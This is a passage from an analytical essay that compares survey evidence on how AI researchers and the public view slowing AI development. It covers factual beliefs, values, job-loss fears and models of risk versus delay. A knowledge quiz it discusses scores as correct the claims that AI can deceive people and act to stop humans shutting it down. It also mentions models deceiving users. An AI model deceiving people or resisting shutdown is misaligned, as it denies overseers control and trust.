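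The gap shrinks to 14 points when the statement is about *encouraging* development. Researchers on balance rejected both encouragement and discouragement, which suggests that many of them want governments to leave the direction of research alone. The public rejected encouragement and leaned towards discouragement. A poll would therefore find the groups close if it asked only about encouragement, but deeply divided if it asked only about discouragement. Using both statements also guards against people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey says, since a public that agreed with everything would not have rejected encouragement by two to one.

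Researchers' dislike of government involvement may also affect their answers about the pace of AI development. About 35% of researchers preferred slower AI progress, but only 24% wanted governments to discourage AI with subjective experience, even though that technology sounds more alarming. A researcher who prefers slower progress doesn't necessarily want a government to impose it.

Dreksler and colleagues found much less agreement between the public and researchers on regulation than Pew did. Hardly anyone in either group wanted governments never to act, but two thirds of the public wanted regulation immediately, while researchers were almost evenly split. Timing may explain the difference. Both groups thought it unlikely that any existing system had subjective experience, so a researcher could reasonably see no need for rules yet. Pew asked about AI that people already use, where the case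 for waiting is weaker.

Researchers and the public gave the same median year, 2050, for when AI with subjective experience would be 50% likely to exist, so the disagreement doesn't come from one group expecting it sooner. Many researchers also see a danger. About 46% thought that such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience, compared with 59% of the public.

The 45 points can't be applied directly to AI in general. Many respondents had probably never thought about the subject, and their reasons for wanting restrictions could include sympathy for a machine that might suffer. Dreksler and colleagues say that their data can't separate concern for AI systems from concern for people. Someone who would ban AI that can suffer might be happy with faster progress on AI that can't.

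### Samples of volunteers and celebrities

The most recent comparison, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, appeared in November 2026 and reports answers collected in 2025 from 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public. Both groups were more pessimistic than their counterparts in Pew's survey. Among practitioners, 46% said AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. For the longer term, such as the next ten years, the figures were 51% and 77%.

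The level of pessimism probably reflects how respondents were recruited more than what the public thinks. Tyler Loakman and Chenghua Lin found respondents through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people swap survey answers, and encouraged them to pass the survey on. Most lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. In Pew's survey, 35% of Americans expected a negative impact over 20 years, compared with 77% in Loakman and Lin's. Differences in country or question could explain some of the gap, but people who volunteer for an AI survey on Reddit are likely to have strong opinions about AI.

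The study criticises Pew for using a survey panel, which it says creates a substantial response bias, but a survey that anyone can find and share is more prone to that bias. Although Pew's panel members may differ from people who never answer surveys, Pew invited people at random and then corrected for known differences, which an open survey does not do.

The study recruited both groups in similar ways, so the gap between them is more informative than either group's level of pessimism. Pessimism about the future was 26 points higher among the public than among practitioners, while Pew found a gap of 20 points. The study had only 76 practitioners, so the margin of error on their figures alone is about 11 points, and the two results are compatible.

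Both groups in the study also answered the same question about whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent. Only 4% of the public thought they should, compared with 31% of practitioners. Majorities of both groups were against it (90% and 64%). As with regulation in Pew's survey, the majorities agreed, but here the public was far more united.

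Comparisons with famous people in AI are even looser. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compares the fears and hopes of 330 American adults with the views of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public feared losing control of AI, while the influential figures put more emphasis on regulation and saw many more benefits. Among the influential figures, academics and people who were not billionaires held views closer to the public's.

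But the two groups never answered the same question. Members of the public entered their fears and hopes on an interactive website built to collect them. For the other group, the team read interviews that *Time* had tailored to each person's achievements, then sorted passages into fears and hopes. An artist who never mentioned losing control of AI may not have feared it, or the interview may have been about art. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that calls for regulation seem to deflect attention from making money, but such interviews can't establish motives. The list also mixed artists, officials and scholars with 43 founders and chief executives, so it doesn't show what company leaders think as a group.

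### Where the gap is large, small or unmeasured

The public and experts disagree most about the expected benefits of AI. This gap appears in both the American and British data, even though the surveys had very different samples, and it is too large for question wording to explain. The two groups are close on several harms, especially false information, and on whether American regulation of AI's use will be too weak. Disagreement about restricting development falls in between, with gaps of 42 to 51 points over AI with subjective experience but much smaller gaps on statements about encouraging development or having no rules at all.

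No survey seems to have asked both groups the same question about the pace of AI, a temporary pause, or a ban on superintelligence. The gap on pace can only be estimated by adjusting separate surveys. It is between 65 and 76 points if researchers' answers haven't changed since 2023, and between 15 and 27 if AI's acceleration has moved their answers by a full step. A gap of zero is unlikely, since the public is more inclined to restrict development wherever a matched question exists, but the plausible range is too wide to support a precise estimate.

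A single split-sample survey could greatly reduce the uncertainty about the size of the gap. In the same month, a random half of each group would answer Pew's question, word for word, and the other half would answer the question Grace and colleagues used. That would separate the effect of the wording from real disagreement. Even 500 researchers per version would reduce the margin of error on their net slower score to seven or eight points, enough to distinguish a gap of 27 points from one of 65.

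## Testing whether the public is mistaken about facts

Most AI researchers think misunderstanding plays some part in people's worries about AI. Of the 671 researchers asked by Grace and colleagues, 55% blamed it largely or almost entirely for concerns about future risks, 29% said "somewhat", and only 2% said "hardly at all". In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5.4% of researchers named public misunderstanding as their greatest worry about AI, more than named existential risk.

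The public may be mistaken about AI because few people outside the field know how these systems work, and much of what they hear about the dangers comes from films, headlines and famous people's warnings. Rogue machines and mass unemployment make good stories, so people may overestimate how likely they are. Some public beliefs also look plainly wrong. In 2023, for example, over a third of British adults thought AI couldn't improve people's lives. People who see no possible benefit in AI have little reason to object to slowing it.

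Still, the 55% figure reflects researchers' opinions about the public and doesn't measure what the public knows. The question didn't specify whose concerns or which ones, so some researchers may have been thinking of people who expect killer robots next year. Many researchers also share the most dramatic concern. In the full survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the 671 were typical, at least 13% of them did so while also blaming misunderstanding for most of other people's concern.

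### Dread and the record of experts

Psychologists were studying lay fears of technology long before chatbots existed. Paul Slovic, whose *Perception of risk* (1987) is the best-known summary of this research, had people rate hazards for overall risk and for qualities such as how familiar, voluntary and controllable they were. In one early study of 30 hazards, ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to be fatal predicted lay people's risk judgements almost perfectly. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every quality, with people seeing it as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. X-rays also involve radiation, but people were much less troubled by them.

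Advanced AI has most of the same qualities. Hardly anyone chose to have it developed, its effects are delayed and poorly understood, and the worst case is a catastrophe. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including the United States and Britain. They found that support for putting safety ahead of innovation was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. They compare this with attitudes to nuclear energy.

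Dread is not necessarily a mistake, though. A person can know exactly how many deaths each source of electricity causes and still object more to a risk that somebody else imposed. Showing that the public is mistaken requires evidence that people get facts or probabilities wrong and that experts do better.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. In the more recent of these studies, the experts differed from the public in social and demographic ways that affect how people see risk. Pew's comparison on AI has the same problem, since its experts were mostly men.

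*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, reports that only one study before 2002 had checked experts' and lay people's risk judgements against the truth. That study's experts came closer to the true annual numbers of deaths, but it had only 15 experts, and its lay people were convenience samples. So the standard view that experts judge risks more accurately may be right for hazards with good statistics. But *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, also by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, concludes that experts' probability estimates are often poor in fields that offer little past data or feedback on earlier judgements. Few subjects, if any, offer less of either than human extinction. AI researchers probably have a real advantage over the public in judging how often chatbots invent facts, but a much smaller one in judging whether AI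 will end in disaster.

### Knowledge and the wish to slow AI

If people want to slow AI because they are mistaken about the facts, those who know more should be less likely to want it slowed. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do, with items ranging from recommending films to feeling genuine emotions, and gave each person a score out of 16. About 24% got at least 12 right, and 15% got 7 or fewer. The table shows how many people in each group thought each reason for or against building advanced AI was a good one.

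| Reason | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For* expert-level AI: curing diseases | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| *For* superhuman AI: solving major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| *Against* expert-level AI: mass unemployment | 67% | 61% | 53% |
| *Against* superhuman AI: becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| *Against* superhuman AI: potential human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |

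If everybody had answered like the high scorers, the share who saw extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI would have risen from 66% to 79%. If people held this view because they were mistaken about the facts, the share should have fallen.

I would not put much weight on that 13-point rise. The test is partly circular because it marks people correct for saying that AI can deceive humans and that it can act to prevent people from shutting it down. Fewer than half of respondents got the first right, and even fewer got the second. Both answers may be true, but a person who already distrusts AI is more likely to guess them, and two extra points are enough to move someone from a score of 10 into the high group.

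The low scorers' answers also varied little across twelve reasons for and against superhuman AI. Between 48% and 59% of them called each reason good, compared with 53% to 79% of high scorers. Some low scorers were probably clicking through without reading, which would both lower their scores and bring these percentages closer together.

People can see a reason not to build superhuman AI without wanting to slow AI down. When people rated policies, an immediate pause ranked second among low scorers, behind heavily regulated development, but fell outside the top three among high scorers, who preferred three kinds of regulation. We can't tell from these rankings which group supported a pause more, since high scorers may have liked regulation even better. But it would be wrong to cite the survey as proof that informed Americans are the ones who want a pause.

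Self-rated knowledge shows nearly the opposite pattern. Of the people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of daily AI users and 39% of low scorers. Informed people are more open to unrestricted development if "informed" means confident or experienced than if it means scoring well on a test.

Lundgren and Tallberg used a less loaded test, which asked respondents to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence. About 23% got all three right. They agreed more strongly than other respondents that AI requires regulation, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and several attitudes.

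Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, and better and worse informed respondents showed a similar preference. Choosing between safety and innovation is much closer to a question about the pace of AI development than general support for regulation is, though it doesn't directly measure views on pace.

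Social position was more strongly related to the preference for safety than knowledge of AI was. The preference was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. The comparison was exploratory, and the knowledge test was crude because recognising the name Anthropic is weak evidence of whether somebody understands AI's risks. Even so, if the gap between the public and researchers were mainly due to differences in knowledge, one would expect test scores to matter at least as much as social position.

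The correlations that best support the idea that the public is mistaken about facts concern exposure to AI and use of it. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI directly and found it lower among Americans with more exposure to AI. Exposure made no difference to support for bans, and education made no difference to support for either policy. Dreksler and colleagues found that members of the public who used generative AI more were less inclined to discourage or ban AI with subjective experience, and less inclined to think it dangerous.

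But using AI is different from understanding it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, using cross-country data and six further studies, that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it. They attribute this to AI seeming more magical to people who don't know how it works. Receptivity to a product isn't a direct measure of how fast people think its makers should improve it, but the result undermines the assumption that ignorance makes people hostile to AI and that they would become less hostile if somebody explained it.

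None of these correlations shows how learning about AI would change a person's views. People who like AI use it more, and people who fear it may read more about it, so opinion could be causing exposure and knowledge instead of the reverse, or temperament could be affecting all three. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concerns about AI were related both to their experience with chatbots and to whether they generally favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. A cautious person might avoid ChatGPT and want AI slowed without being mistaken about anything.

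The surveys also can't rule out lay error, because even the best-informed quarter of the public knows far less about AI than someone who publishes research on it. They can show that the difference between poor and fair knowledge has little effect on opinion, but not that a researcher's knowledge would have no effect.

### Informing people and asking again

A better test is to ask people a question, inform them, and ask it again. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such a test from a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, summarised the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions.

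Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Responses from 89 of the roughly 180 people present could be matched across the two surveys. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from about 50% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

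Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the event, people's estimates had little to do with how familiar they were with the arguments, but afterwards the less familiar gave higher estimates. If information were correcting a mistake by the public, the newcomers should have moved towards the experts.

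The audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title and was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question was 5%. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the argument they had just heard. Nobody asked them about slowing AI. At most, the results show that an hour with a persuasive critic makes newcomers more worried, and an hour with a persuasive optimist might well have made them less worried.

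The same problem affects most experiments that give people information. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), in a summary of earlier research, reports that support for regulation tends to increase when people learn of specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions. This shows that the public had not already taken all these risks into account, and that not knowing about them made people less worried than they would otherwise be. A fair test of whether the public is mistaken has to tell people what researchers know about benefits as well as harms.

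Deliberative polls try to test whether the public is mistaken about facts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, in which a representative sample of the public answers a survey, learns about and discusses the issue, and then answers again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that participants measurably gain knowledge and that their average opinions often change substantially. In 2017, South Korea used such a poll to help decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The organisers surveyed participants before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session, so analysts could separate the effect of the information from that of the discussion.

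No deliberative poll seems to have asked a random sample how fast AI should be developed, and there may be no cheaper substitute for running one. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to recreate the South Korean poll with AI agents built from the participants' own survey records, but the agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. A real poll could raise or lower support for slowing AI, since balanced information might reassure people who see no benefits in AI and alarm people who had never heard of a model deceiving its users.

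### Fear of losing a job

Job losses are one of the few subjects on which public fears can be compared with good data. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20% in March 2026, when the team first asked all workers and not only those who used AI at work. A worried minority accounts for much of that average, since 53% of non-users and 40% of users put their risk below 5%.

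To see how large 20% is, convert it to a monthly rate. If a fifth of workers lost their jobs to AI over 24 months, the share losing them each month would be

$$1-(1-0.20)^{1/24} \approx 0.9\%.$$

About 1.1% of employed Americans move into unemployment each month for all reasons combined. If AI had already been destroying jobs at the rate workers expect, it would have caused most of those moves, or the total would have risen sharply.

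Hartley and colleagues looked for smaller effects by comparing occupations. Their model is

$$y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \beta\,(D_o \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{ot},$$

where $y_{ot}$ is an outcome for occupation $o$ in month $t$, such as the share of its workers who become unemployed. The term $\alpha_o$ removes lasting differences between occupations, and $\delta_t$ removes anything that affects all of them in the same month, such as a recession. $D_o$ is the share of the occupation's workers one would expect to use AI, given the tasks they do, and $\text{Post}_t$ equals one from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. The estimate of $\beta$ therefore shows whether things got worse in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the others.

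Occupations with more expected AI use did slightly worse, but not by more than chance could explain. An occupation with ten points more expected AI use had 2.7% fewer job postings, and its monthly rate of moving into unemployment was 0.14 points higher. The margins of error allow for 8% fewer postings, or a monthly rate of moving into unemployment 0.37 points higher, about a third above the usual 1.1%. The study is therefore strong evidence against mass layoffs, but not against moderate damage in exposed occupations.

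Other evidence is less reassuring. When Hartley and colleagues measured exposure with an Anthropic score based largely on how people actually use AI, the fall in postings was 11% and clearly significant. They distrust this result because firms that are already cutting costs may be the ones adopting AI. Some other economists have found losses among young and entry-level workers. The postings data also end in February 2025 and the layoffs data in late 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

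The workers forecast job losses over the two years ending in March 2028. They didn't say that AI had already put a large share of Americans out of work, which would have been false in 2025. Hartley and colleagues say they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing losses that haven't arrived or misreading their own experience of AI.

It seems clear that the fear doesn't come from unfamiliarity. People who used AI at work put their risk at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Among users in similar occupations and demographic groups, risk estimates were 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours of AI use a week. The more fearful users were also more likely to use AI for programming and mathematics, and less likely to use it for writing. Many of them have presumably watched it do a central part of their job. They may still be wrong, because a programmer who has seen AI write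 code still doesn't know whether the employer will want fewer programmers or more software.

Correcting people's beliefs about how many jobs AI has already eliminated might not change many minds about the pace of AI. Someone who learned that AI had eliminated few jobs by the end of 2025 could reasonably reply that this is the best time to slow it down.

### The objection to blaming ignorance

Many sociologists would say that this line of inquiry starts from a mistaken premise. Like O'Donovan and colleagues, they object to blaming mistrust on ignorance, an explanation that critics call the deficit model because it treats the public as short of knowledge and the experts' view as the standard. Researchers who accept the model look for mistakes among the public but rarely among experts. This criticism fairly applies to the question put to the 671 researchers, since nobody asked a matching sample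 of the public how much researchers' optimism comes from misunderstanding society.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied missile guidance, argued that people who work directly on a technology can be less certain about it than people who rely on it from one step removed, because those who work on it see its flaws and the guesswork behind its test results. O'Donovan and colleagues think AI fits this pattern, and they interpret their survey as showing more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology.

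I don't think their survey shows this. It found that researchers have many different worries, but people can disagree widely while each feels sure. Where "don't know" was an option, researchers chose it less often than the public did. Asked whether companies may train AI on publicly available text and images, 5% of researchers said they didn't know, compared with 25% of the British public in an earlier poll. MacKenzie's idea probably applies better to executives, investors and enthusiastic users than to the general public. The Harvard newcomers may be another example, since their confidence in their estimates rose more than anyone else's after about an hour on the subject.

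The sociologists' objection doesn't make facts irrelevant. Whether AI has already caused mass layoffs and whether it can deceive people are questions with right answers, whoever gives them. Getting such facts wrong can make a person more or less keen to slow AI. Britons who think AI can't improve anyone's life would probably be less keen to slow it if they learned more about its medical uses, while Americans who don't know that AI can deceive people might become keener if they found out.

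Suppose Dana, the imaginary nurse, believes that one of the hospital's new systems decides which patients get a bed, when it only predicts how busy each ward will be. A ten-minute explanation would remove that objection, but Dana would still be working with two systems that nobody had trained the staff to use.

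## Testing whether the groups value outcomes differently

Two people can agree about every fact and still disagree about how fast AI should develop. A simple model shows how. Let $p$ be the chance that AI does severe harm at the present pace, and $r$ the share of that chance that slowing would remove. Let $L$ be the weight a person gives to the harm, and $C$ the weight they give to the cost of delay, such as later cures and slower economic growth. Slowing is worthwhile if

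$$p \times r \times L > C.$$

Suppose two people both put $p$ at 5% and $r$ at 20%. They agree that slowing would lower the chance of severe harm by one percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 100 times as bad as the delay. If one thinks the harm is 50 times as bad and the other thinks it is 200 times as bad, the first will oppose slowing and the second will support it, even though their estimates of the risk are the same.

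$p$ and $r$ are beliefs, which evidence could correct, while $L$ and $C$ are partly values. For example, how many years a slowdown would add to the search for a cancer drug is a factual question, but whether that wait is worse than a slightly higher chance of disaster is a value judgment. A survey would show that the public and researchers have different values only if it found that they still disagree about the pace of AI development when they agree on the facts.

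The 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues came closest to testing whether the groups value outcomes differently. The public and AI researchers gave the same median date for AI with subjective experience, but their net agreement that it should be discouraged differed by 45 points. Different values may explain some of that gap, but different beliefs about the risks may too, because the public was also 13 points more likely to think such AI especially dangerous.

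### Whose lives count, and how much risk is acceptable

Philosophers and economists have worked out how much the case for slowing AI development can depend on values alone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could develop therapies that reverse ageing and cures for all diseases.

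His figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, gives a rough value for the ratio of $L$ to $C$. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would result in that many deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, about 129 times as many. With $p$ at 5% and $r$ at 20%, a one-year delay is therefore just worthwhile. A two-year delay that removed no more risk would not be, since the ratio falls to about 65.

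Bostrom's own models favour speed more strongly. In the simplest, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because rejuvenation would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching superintelligence has a chance $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as $(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$, so for any $x$ below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But this model compares launching now with never launching. In the models where people can wait for safer systems, it is usually best to wait a few years if the initial risk is substantial, and often best to launch immediately if it is low.

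Counting future generations can reverse these results. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can then be best, provided they make extinction less likely. In an online discussion of his paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objects that people also care about things other than their own life-years, such as their children's lives. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's forecasts but shares these concerns would have a much larger $L$.

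Attitudes to risk matter as well. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), models a society that can have much faster economic growth if it accepts some chance of extinction. He describes the benefit of consuming an amount $c$ with a standard formula,

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where a higher $\gamma$ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the formula behaves like a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption is worth the same. In that case the gains from AI can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. When $\gamma$ is 2, unlimited consumption is worth only twice as much as the first doubling, and the models become very cautious. The chance of extinction and the speed of growth can be the same in both cases, so only the preference about consumption has changed.

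These models show that differences in values could produce a gap of any size, but not that the public and AI researchers actually hold different values. No survey seems to have asked both groups how much future generations should count.

### Measuring the weights

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to measure how the two groups weigh risks and benefits. The study surveyed 1,100 German adults and 119 academics, mostly in Germany, who work on AI. Each person rated 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71 that included "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how risky each development would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

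The team then estimated how strongly people's ratings of risk and usefulness predicted their overall verdict. Usefulness counted 3.2 times as much as risk for the academics and 1.95 times as much for the public. Relative to usefulness, risk counted about 1.6 times as much for the public as for the academics.

This looks like good evidence of different values, but it doesn't explain why the academics were more positive. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average verdict was −4 and the public's was about −20. The equation that Brauner and colleagues fitted to the academics' answers is

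$$V = -10.1 - 0.195R + 0.623B,$$

where $V$ is the verdict, $R$ the risk and $B$ the usefulness. Putting in the public's average ratings, 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for usefulness, gives −20.1, almost exactly the public's real verdict. In other words, academics who saw as much risk and as little usefulness as the public would have been just as negative. They gave risk less weight, but they also started from a lower baseline, and the two differences cancel out.

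Values could still have affected the ratings themselves. "Useful" is partly a value judgement, since one person may call an AI that writes songs useful and another may see no point in it. The equation also uses risk to the respondent, because the team dropped its question about risk to society when the answers to both turned out very similar. A professor with a secure job could reasonably give personal risk little weight when judging AI overall. The expert sample is also weak, because the team recruited it partly through its own contacts, who could forward the invitation, and fewer than half of its 119 members described themselves as experts or recognised authorities.

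Pew Research Center's 2024 comparison allows a rougher check on jobs. In it, 64% of the public and 39% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years. The gap in concern was wider, with 56% of the public and 25% of experts extremely or very concerned about job losses. So at least 14% of all experts expected fewer jobs but were not highly concerned. That is more than a third of the experts who expected fewer jobs, compared with a minimum of one in eight among members of the public who expected the same.

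Experts and the public made similar forecasts for several occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. Experts were much more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. So experts' lower concern does not come from a general belief that AI won't eliminate jobs. They may expect smaller losses overall or think that displaced workers will find other work, which would both be differences of belief. But they may also give the losses less weight, or expect them to affect other people.

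The benefits lost through delay raise a similar problem. Pew found that 74% of experts thought AI extremely or very likely to make people more productive over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. A group that expects so little from AI will think a delay would lose little, whatever its values. Yet only 22% of experts, and 6% of the public, thought AI that likely to make people happier. At least 52% of experts therefore thought AI extremely or very likely to make people more productive but not to make them happier. Someone who shared their forecasts but cared mainly about happiness would think little was lost by waiting.

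### What people hope for and fear

Answers in people's own words give a better idea of what they value. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Pew asked those who gave either rating for their main reason.

Among those who saw high risks, 27% said AI would weaken human abilities and connections, the most common reason. Another 18% mentioned the loss of accurate information, and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. Among those who saw high benefits, 41% mentioned efficiency, mostly because it would free people's time for better things.

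The first and last of these reasons can describe the same event. Both sides expect AI to take over tasks that people now do with effort, but they disagree about whether losing that effort is a benefit or a harm. A woman in her thirties told Pew that overcoming obstacles is "essential to forming our character". Learning more about what AI can do would not resolve her objection, because it gets stronger as AI gets more capable.

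The same survey asked about something close to the cost of delay. It found that 51% of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, but only 21% were as concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI. The question was about using AI, not developing it, but the answers suggest that many Americans put a low value on $C$.

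Labow's September 2026 poll for AP-NORC asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

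Control, workers and innovation mattered about equally to Democrats and Republicans, but more Democrats rated the environment highly and more Republicans rated competing with other countries highly. People rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to accept less innovation in exchange for more control. A Fox News poll in May 2026 did ask people to choose, and Balara reports that most registered voters thought protecting the public interest should take priority over promoting innovation.

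These polls show what the public values, but none of them included AI researchers, so they can't show that experts value something else. Researchers might have ranked the same aims in the same order, since 70% of those in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

### Different stakes

Even if the groups weigh outcomes differently, their circumstances may explain the difference, rather than their ethics. Suppose a machine-learning engineer expects AI to raise her salary, and a call-centre worker expects it to eliminate his job. Both believe people should look after their own families first. The engineer therefore opposes slowing AI development and the worker supports it, but they would probably take the opposite positions if they swapped jobs.

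In Pew's comparison, 76% of AI experts thought the increased use of AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, and 15% thought the opposite. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm and 33% weren't sure. Fortune reports that Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job loss, including his own. A slowdown would let him keep his job longer but delay gains that most experts expect to share.

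But a person's own prospects don't determine how they judge AI's effect on the country. Since 56% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States, at least 20% must have expected to benefit themselves without expecting the country to benefit. These experts have a stake in fast progress, but they evidently don't assume that what is good for them is good for everyone else.

The differences between male and female experts point the same way. Of the men, 81% expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with 64% of the women. The gap was wider on national impact, which 63% of the men and 36% of the women viewed positively. At least 28% of the women therefore expected to gain from AI without expecting it to be good for the country, compared with at least 18% of the men. Female experts were still about twice as likely as men in the general public (31%) to expect a personal benefit.

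Despite those prospects, female experts were less enthusiastic than male experts. Among the women, 30% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 53% of the men, and 67% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, compared with 54% of the men. Both groups had presented or published at AI conferences, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. The men and women may have different values, or they may work in different parts of the field, since Pew's conferences ranged from technical research to ethics. Their experiences may also differ. 27% of the women thought that the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men.

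Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) compares three other groups and separates safety from the sharing of gains. It reports an April 2026 survey of about 100 institutional investors, 105 senior executives and 1,000 American adults. Just Capital, which polls Americans on how companies should behave, limited the public sample to people who used AI or had some interest in it, which helps explain why 70% of them expected AI to be good for society within five years.

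The groups had fairly similar views on safety spending. Among the public, 59% thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment (excluding infrastructure) on safety, as did 56% of investors. Most executives (54%) thought 5% or less was enough, so at most 46% wanted more. The investor and executive samples had about 100 people each, which gives margins of error of around 10 points, so the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

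Support for displaced workers divided the groups much more. Among the public, 58% backed spending over 5% of AI investment on retraining, severance and similar help, compared with 43% of investors and 17% of executives. Investors were less supportive than the public even though more of them expected AI to increase unemployment (82% against 58%). When Just Capital asked where AI's profits should go, the public most often chose the workforce (63%) and lower prices (57%), while executives most often chose research and development (72%) and shareholders (54%).

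Executives' answers match their position, since they would have to find the money for safety and answer to shareholders. But investors also bear the cost of safety spending, and they supported it about as often as the public did. Perhaps people who own shares in many companies would lose more from a general disaster than any one company would save by spending less on safety. The survey did not include AI researchers as a separate group and had no question about the pace of AI development, so it shows only that what people stand to gain or lose can affect their views on safety spending.

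### Whether slowing would work

Many opponents of a slowdown accept that AI is dangerous and care a great deal about the danger, but they have doubts about $r$. The best-known version is President Trump's objection that China would gain an advantage. An American law would bind only American developers, so Chinese developers could continue at full speed. The world would then get the same dangerous systems slightly later, from companies that the US government can't regulate. Voluntary agreements have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a company that ignores one can take customers and staff from those that keep it.

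The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters when $p$ is 5% and a slowdown everyone joined would remove 20% of the risk.

| Belief about the slowdown | Resulting $r$ | How many times worse than the delay the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody will join | 20% | 100 |
| One chance in four that everybody joins; otherwise no effect | 5% | 400 |
| One chance in four that everybody joins; otherwise the risk rises by a tenth | −2.5% | No weight is enough |

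The person who thought the harm was 200 times as bad as the delay supports slowing in the first row and opposes it in the second. In the third row, slowing makes disaster more likely, so caring more about disaster strengthens the case against slowing. Dana, the imaginary nurse who would accept a slowdown only if China joined, has the same values whether or not China joins, but she expects a different $r$ in each case.

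The most obvious reply from supporters of slowing is that the argument counts against one country slowing by itself, not against an agreement that includes China. The dispute then becomes whether each side could check what the other was doing, which several of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted. The company staff who signed the July 2026 statement wanted work on tools for pacing AI internationally, which would make sense if such checks are possible but not yet ready.

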